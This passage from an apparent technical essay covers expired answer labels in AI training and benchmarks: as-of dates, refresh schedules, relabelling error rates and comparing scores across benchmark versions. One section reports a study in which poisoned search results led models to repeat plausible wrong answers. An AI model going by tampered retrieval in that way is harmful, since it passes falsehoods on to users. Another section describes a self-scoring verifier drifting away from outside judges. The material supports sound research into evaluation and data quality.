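The wording explains only part of the difference, because moving the same "today is" sentence from the system prompt into the question helped six of eight models. Offering a tool that returns the date didn't solve the problem either. Without instructions to use it, five of six models never called it, and the sixth, GPT-6-Luna, called it for 29% of questions and gave the old province every time. These are single runs, and Phan and Nguyen added the comparison after their main experiment.

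The old answers may partly reflect a reasonable reading of the question, since someone who names an abolished district might want the answer from before the reform. In the study by Jiang and colleagues, old passages in BoolQ similarly led models back to old answers. When Phan and Nguyen used the new ward names, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 usually gave the new province first. But DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash still gave the old province for 82% of the ward names that had also existed before the reform, so this explanation doesn't fit every model.

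A model can also repeat the date correctly without applying it. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) put different years in the system prompt of a small model trained to use them. When asked for the current year, the model gave the one in the prompt 94.6% of the time. They also had it continue phrases such as "In 1960 there", to find the year when it switched from "was" to "is" or "will". That year matched the prompt only 1.7% of the time. Verb tense is a narrow test, and the largest Qwen3.5 model they tried did better, matching the prompt 53% of the time.

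Models answer more accurately if the prompt includes the date a source stopped applying. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) tested models on 50 documents that newer guidance had replaced, with the question dated either before or after the replacement. Dates alone changed the answers only a little. When the prompt also included the date the document stopped being valid, Qwen2.5-72B switched to the newer answer in all 50 cases. Llama-3.1-70B switched in 47 cases when that date was in a sentence and in all 50 when it was in a table. Smaller models improved less. A developer who gives a model or an AI judge a dated source should therefore include the "valid to" date as well as the publication date.

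None of these studies trained a model with the reward rule above. Phan and Nguyen leave open whether further training could make models answer from the current map by default.

### Forgetting what happened later

Questions about the past require a model to ignore later events. In *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) told three models to answer as if their knowledge ended on an earlier date. This worked for about 82.5% of questions that asked directly about a changed fact, but only 19.2% of questions whose answers were indirectly affected by a later event.

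One indirect question was when, as of 2018, the Tokyo Olympics would take place. The right answer is 2020, the year then planned, because nobody knew that the pandemic would delay the Games until 2021. A label for such a question has to store what people expected on the as-of date, which can differ from what later happened.

DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, succeeded on 70% to 72% of the indirect questions. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) found that prompts based on recalling relevant knowledge also helped, most of all on indirect questions.

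### Side effects of adding a date

Adding a date to a question can lead a model to answer as if something had changed. When Phan and Nguyen added dates to questions about wards that had stayed in the same province, Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3 sometimes placed the ward in a neighbouring province, and their accuracy fell by about 20 percentage points. A training set therefore needs dated questions whose answers have stayed the same as well as ones whose answers have changed.

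The date in a prompt also affects answers that have nothing to do with time. In *Dating the Model*, Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026) tested nine models with system-prompt dates from throughout 2024. The gap between a model's scores on its best and worst dates was up to 6 percentage points on multiple-choice questions and 14 on mathematics. No date was consistently better. These gaps are the extremes for a whole year, so two ordinary dates would usually differ by less.

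Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend removing the date from tests, or fixing and reporting it. Training on changing facts may need the date, but the program can give every attempt in a GRPO group the same one, so any general effect of the date should mostly cancel out. A developer who uses another company's model as a judge may not be able to control the date. GPT-5.1 received the current date even when the researchers left the system prompt empty, because OpenAI's servers had added it.

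### When the dates are uncertain

People rarely know an end date in advance. In 2025, a developer could not have known when Tim Cook would stop running Apple. Even an announced date can change, as the start of the AI Act's high-risk duties did. The condition $d \le c$ avoids both problems because the label never covers a date that nobody has checked.

Some changes have no exact date. With the population records above, a question that says "as of June 2023" gets no training signal, so neither answer is rewarded during the disputed months. Dhingra and colleagues instead divided time into years and accepted every answer that was valid at some point in the year. This keeps more questions, but if a footballer changes clubs in July, both clubs count as correct for the whole year. Hossain and colleagues kept only handovers in which one office-holder's term ended as the next began. This makes their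 labels clearer but leaves out vacancies, which a model also has to handle.

Even good official records can contain mistakes. Phan and Nguyen checked Vietnam's table of 10,565 pairs matching old wards to new ones against another source and the legal resolutions, and found three wrong codes and one missing pair. Few subjects have records this complete. Ahmed and colleagues could automatically save copies of only 39 of the 87 official pages behind their medical questions. For the others, they kept the web address and a note on the attempt, so if one of these pages changes, the dates in the record may be impossible to confirm.

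The rule can also skew what a model practises. A developer might safely go years without rechecking the chemical symbol for gold, but an exchange rate needs checking every day. If the checks fall behind, most of the questions that still earn rewards will be about stable facts or the past, and the model will get little practice at finding out what is true now.

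## When and how should labels be refreshed?

How often to recheck a label depends on how fast its answer changes, what a check costs and how much harm a wrong label does. With the invented costs used below, a slow-changing answer needs a check about every 1.4 years and a faster-changing one about every five months.

An automatic relabeller that gets one answer in ten wrong can add more errors than it removes when run on a whole training set. Developers can also wait for a check to fail before relabelling, replace old tasks with new ones, or keep only questions whose answers can't change.

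### Weekly updates

FreshQA is a set of factual questions that its maintainers relabel on a schedule. On the FreshLLMs project page, they promise to update it weekly or on request, and they ask users to report any changes they have missed. Each version is dated, and the old versions stay online.

They have mostly kept to the schedule. A May 2025 copy of the page, held by the open-source software index Ecosyste.ms, lists 54 versions since 26 February 2024, or about one every eight days. The longest gap was 47 days, from 18 December 2024 to 3 February 2025, so an answer that changed just before Christmas could have stayed wrong for six weeks. The updates continued until at least 21 April 2026, the date of the version used in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026).

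FreshQA's maintainers also record how fast each answer changes. Of the 418 questions that Yang and colleagues used, 144 have answers that change fast, 127 have answers that change slowly and 147 have answers that never change. Checking only the fast-changing answers each week would therefore cover about a third of these questions.

Updates help only developers who download them, and question sets about recent events can contain other mistakes. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (2026) combined 49 FreshQA questions with 95 from two other sets. The researchers later found errors in the reference answers, but still scored against the original answers and examined the errors separately.

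### Waiting for a check to fail

Another policy is to repair a label only when something goes wrong. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* leaves out 16 that don't run reliably on its machines. Typical causes are tests that need network access and library versions incompatible with the project's code. SWE-bench's developers have fixed many such faults. Anthropic left some tasks out of its earlier evaluations, then fixed them and used all 500.

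Under this policy, developers spend money only on tasks with a visible fault. It works well for missing packages, which produce an error, but it misses expired answers such as "China", because the resulting rewards look normal. For facts, developers have to check for outdated answers themselves, for example by searching for the current answer and comparing it with the stored one.

In *How to Stop Shipping Low-Quality RL Environments (with Examples)*, Auriel W, who has worked on reinforcement learning for Google's Gemini, advises developers to fix an environment that fails in more than 5% of attempts before they blame the model, and to discard faulty attempts instead of training on them. The 5% threshold is a rule of thumb based on experience, not an experiment, and developers can apply it only to failures they notice.

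### Replacing old tasks with new ones

*SWE-rebench* (Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues, 2025) describes how the cloud company Nebius continuously collects new coding tasks. The researchers started with about 450,000 proposed code changes on GitHub and used simple filters to narrow them to 153,400 candidates. A language model read each project's files and wrote installation instructions. The researchers then ran the tests with and without the developers' repair, and kept 21,336 tasks. They pinned the exact version of every dependency from the start.

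*SWE-rebench V2* (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues, 2026) extended the collection from Python to 20 programming languages. It includes more than 32,000 tasks with stored images and another 120,000 with only installation instructions. An agent works out the installation once for each project, and a second run confirms that it can be repeated. Some tasks carry warnings, such as that they rely on an outside service, to help developers predict which ones will break.

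Nebius also runs a public leaderboard on new tasks. Badertdinov said in a talk that the team tests about 30 models each month on tasks from the month before (AI Engineer, *SWE-rebench*, 2026). The team collects 10% more tasks than it needs because some faults appear only when a model attempts the task. People check the final selection. Several of the new tasks' images once had dates in the 1970s, which broke every test that depended on the time. The leaderboard set had grown to 860 tasks by June 2026 (Andriushchenko, *swe-rebench/swe-rebench-leaderboard*, 2026).

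New tasks reduce contamination as well as expiry, since older models can't have seen them in training. But they start to age immediately, and they may have faults that people had already removed from an older set. Badertdinov and colleagues trained a model to screen the original tasks and tested it on 413 human-labeled examples. It was 67% accurate on whether the tests were fair, compared with 56% for always giving the more common answer. On whether the problem description was clear, it was 79% accurate, compared with 80% for the same baseline. A developer who replaces old tasks automatically may therefore swap expired labels for ones that were wrong from the start.

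### Keeping only questions that cannot change

People selected questions with permanent answers for SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. In *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?*, Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025) trained a small classifier to do this automatically. Its average F1 score, which counts both false positives and false negatives, was 0.91 out of 1, compared with 0.81 for GPT-4.1.

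The classifier wrongly accepted "What is the most popular social network in the world?" as permanent and wrongly rejected a question about the area of Liechtenstein. It rejected permanent questions about twice as often as it accepted changeable ones. For a training set, wrong rejections are the better kind of error, because they only lose examples, while wrong acceptances add labels that may expire.

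Dropping questions whose answers can change requires almost no maintenance, and it removes few questions from older sets. Pletenev and colleagues classed about 10% of the questions in six such sets as changeable. Natural Questions had the highest share, at 18%.

Training a model only on questions with permanent answers would give it little practice with much of what people actually ask. Pletenev and colleagues collected real questions to an AI assistant, and most had changeable answers, so they had to generate 1,449 questions with permanent answers to balance the data.

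### How often to check a label

Suppose a developer checks a label every $\Delta$ years at a cost of $c$ per check, or $c/\Delta$ per year. Suppose also that the answer changes at a steady rate of $\lambda$ per year, and that an expired label does harm worth $h$ for each year it stays in use.

The chance that the label expires between two checks is about $\lambda\Delta$. If it does, it stays wrong for half the interval on average, so the expected harm is $\lambda\Delta \times h\Delta/2$ per interval, or $h\lambda\Delta/2$ per year. The total yearly cost per label is

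$$C(\Delta) \approx \frac{c}{\Delta} + \frac{h\lambda\Delta}{2}$$

A longer interval lowers the first term and raises the second. The cost is lowest where the derivative is zero:

$$-\frac{c}{\Delta^2}+\frac{h\lambda}{2}=0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \Delta=\sqrt{\frac{2c}{h\lambda}}$$

With $c$ = \$2 and $h$ = \$40, this gives:

| Changes per year ($\lambda$) | Best interval | Yearly cost per label |
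|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.4 years | \$2.83 |
| 0.5 | 5 months | \$8.94 |

The \$2 and \$40 are invented for illustration, and the harm from one expired label is very hard to price. But because the formula takes a square root, an error in that estimate has a limited effect. If the true harm is four times the estimate, the interval should be half as long, but keeping the longer one raises the total cost by only 25%.

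The formula assumes that answers change at random, that every check finds the right answer, that expired labels stay wrong, and that the label is always in use. The last assumption often fails in training, because a label does harm only when a training run uses it. A developer who trains twice a year should check just before each run. Changes aren't always random either. For an elected office, a check the day after an inauguration is more useful than one a month before.

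The approximation also breaks down for answers that change very often. A correct label lasts $1/\lambda$ years on average, so a check can't prevent more than $h/\lambda$ of harm. With these costs, $h/\lambda$ is less than the \$2 price of the check if the answer changes more than 20 times a year. It would then be cheaper to remove the question, give it an as-of date or have the grader look up the answer.

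Automatic alarms can make frequent checks affordable. Suppose a program can check whether an answer has changed, at 10 cents per check, and a person relabels only the questions it flags, at \$2 each. At $\lambda = 0.5$, the program should run about every five weeks. The yearly cost per label falls from \$8.94 to \$3, with \$1 each for the program, the remaining harm and the relabelling. This assumes the program misses nothing and raises no false alarms.

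### A refresh that adds errors

Real relabellers make mistakes. Take a set of 100,000 labels in which 12,750 belong to time-sensitive questions. Suppose that 24.19% of those have expired and that every other label is right, so the set has about 3,084 errors. A program that is 89.52% accurate then replaces some or all of the labels:

| Labels replaced | Errors fixed | Correct labels spoiled | Errors afterwards |
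|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 3,084 |
| Time-sensitive only | 2,761 | 1,013 | 1,336 |
| All | 2,761 | 10,157 | 10,480 |

Relabelling a group of questions helps only if the share of wrong labels in the group is higher than the relabeller's error rate, here 10.48%. The share is 24.19% among the time-sensitive questions, so relabelling them removes more than half of the errors. It is only about 3% in the whole set, so relabelling everything more than triples the errors.

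The inputs come from different studies. Zhang and colleagues found that 12.75% of Search-R1's training questions were time-sensitive. Jiang and colleagues published the other two figures, the drift score for Natural Questions and the accuracy of their web search. The drift score is probably too low, but even if 35% of the time-sensitive labels had expired, the set would start with about 4,460 errors, far fewer than relabelling everything would leave.

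The accuracy figure rests on 105 answers, so the true value could be anywhere from about 82% to 94%. Even at 82%, relabelling only the time-sensitive questions would reduce errors. The program might also do better on permanent facts than on changing ones, which would make relabelling everything less harmful than the table suggests. Jiang and colleagues say they built the search to study old labels, not to replace routine updating.

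A safer method is to have the program flag disagreements and let a person decide. In this example it would flag about 4,000 of the 12,750 time-sensitive labels. If the person always decided correctly, at most 323 errors would remain, all where the program had found the same outdated answer as the label. Developers can also require several runs of the program to agree, as Ye and colleagues did with medical scores, but the runs can all make the same mistake.

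### A verifier that labels its own data

A refresh also needs information that the old verifier didn't have. Chen and Pan (2026), in *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators*, studied an image generator whose reward is its own estimate of whether each picture matches the request. They checked these rewards against scores from three outside judging models that weren't used in this training.

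When Chen and Pan froze the verifier, its rank correlation with the outside judges fell from 0.76 to 0.18 as training changed the generator. They also tested whether regular updates would prevent this, by training the generator for five rounds of 2,000 steps and retraining the verifier between rounds on its own labels for new pictures. Agreement with the outside judges recovered briefly after each update, then fell again. The highest agreement in a round dropped from 0.50 to 0.19 over the five rounds.

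Only the generator's output had changed, so these labels had not expired. Still, relabelling facts from memory has a similar weakness. A language model that still gives China as the most populous country would confirm the old answer, and the record would show a recent check.

In their repaired system, Chen and Pan locked the verifier after 250 training steps and had the outside judges score only one picture in 16. This system did better on two image tests than one in which outside judges scored every picture. A comparable safeguard for factual labels would be to have people check a sample of the new answers against outside sources at every refresh.

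### Who checks the source?

Outside sources can also be wrong or out of date. Yang and colleagues changed web search results to give plausible wrong answers to FreshQA questions. Some of these answers had once been right, such as Olaf Scholz for the chancellor of Germany. On average, 14 models repeated the wrong answer 68% of the time, and 56% of the time even on questions each could answer correctly without searching.

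The models repeated wrong answers from search results most often for fast-changing facts, the ones that most need refreshing. Four stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, still repeated wrong answers about half the time on a smaller set of questions. These rates apply when the search results are wrong, and Yang and colleagues did not measure how often that happens. The models were less likely to repeat the errors when they were told to verify the results.

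A relabelling program that uses an outdated page could put back the answer it was supposed to replace. Someone other than the relabeller should check the source, its date and whether a second source is independent. Two news sites that copied the same agency report count as one source. Projects often have few people to do these checks. FreshQA's page lists five people who helped with updates, and the project otherwise relies on its maintainers and on reports from users.

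### Comparing scores across versions

Scores from before and after a refresh may not be comparable. The table combines January 2026 results for SWE-rebench from AI-Radar (2026), a technology news site, with February results from its *SWE-rebench*.

| Model | January, 48 tasks | February, 57 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.7% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2 (medium) | 51.0% | 64.4% |
| GLM-5 | 42.1% | 62.8% |

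The same models gained between 13 and 21 points in a month, but both the tasks and the rules had changed. AI Productivity's *SWE-rebench February Results* (2026) reports that the February update replaced an 80-step limit with a limit on how much text the agent could work with. Chance may also explain part of the gains, because the standard error of the difference in scores between two task sets this small can be nearly 10 points.

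Let $S(m,v)$ be the score of model $m$ on version $v$. Someone who compared GLM-5 in February with GPT-5.2 in January would find GLM-5 ahead by 11.8 points. That difference has two parts:

$$\underbrace{S(\text{GLM},\text{Feb})-S(\text{GPT},\text{Feb})}_{-1.6}+\underbrace{S(\text{GPT},\text{Feb})-S(\text{GPT},\text{Jan})}_{+13.4}=11.8$$

On the same tasks, GLM-5 was 1.6 points behind. The apparent lead came entirely from the change of version.

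Running every model on each new version avoids this mistake, although the order of close models can still change. In the original SWE-rebench results, DeepSeek's March 2025 model scored higher than its December 2024 model on tasks from January 2025 (21.7% to 19.1%), but lower on tasks from March and April (21.3% to 21.9%). Using more tasks in each version makes such reversals less likely. AI-Radar's *SWE-rebench Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the next update had 110 tasks and covered March, April and part of May. For a model that solves half the tasks, going from 48 tasks to 110 cuts the standard error from about 7 percentage points to 5.

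Repairing a test without renaming it can also make scores incomparable. OpenAI reported GPT-5's score on 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, Anthropic reported Claude Sonnet 3.7's on 489, and Epoch AI uses 484. Leaving out 23 tasks makes the score on the full set uncertain by up to 4.6 points. AI Productivity lists the top six models on SWE-bench Verified within 1.3 points of each other.

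The work needed to compare an old model with a new one depends on the refresh policy:

| Policy | What changes | How to make scores comparable |
|---|---|---|
| Relabel on a schedule | Some answers | Grade saved responses against the answers that were correct when the models gave them |
| Repair after a failed check | Some tests or environments | Grade saved outputs again with the repaired tests |
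| Replace old tasks | The tasks | Run the old model on the new tasks |
| Keep only permanent questions | Nothing | No extra work |

Running an old model again is impossible if its company has withdrawn it, so developers should save its outputs as well as its score.

New labels can also change the reward in the middle of a training run, even if the model has not improved. To detect this, a developer can grade the same saved responses with both the old and new labels. Any difference in reward then comes from the labels.
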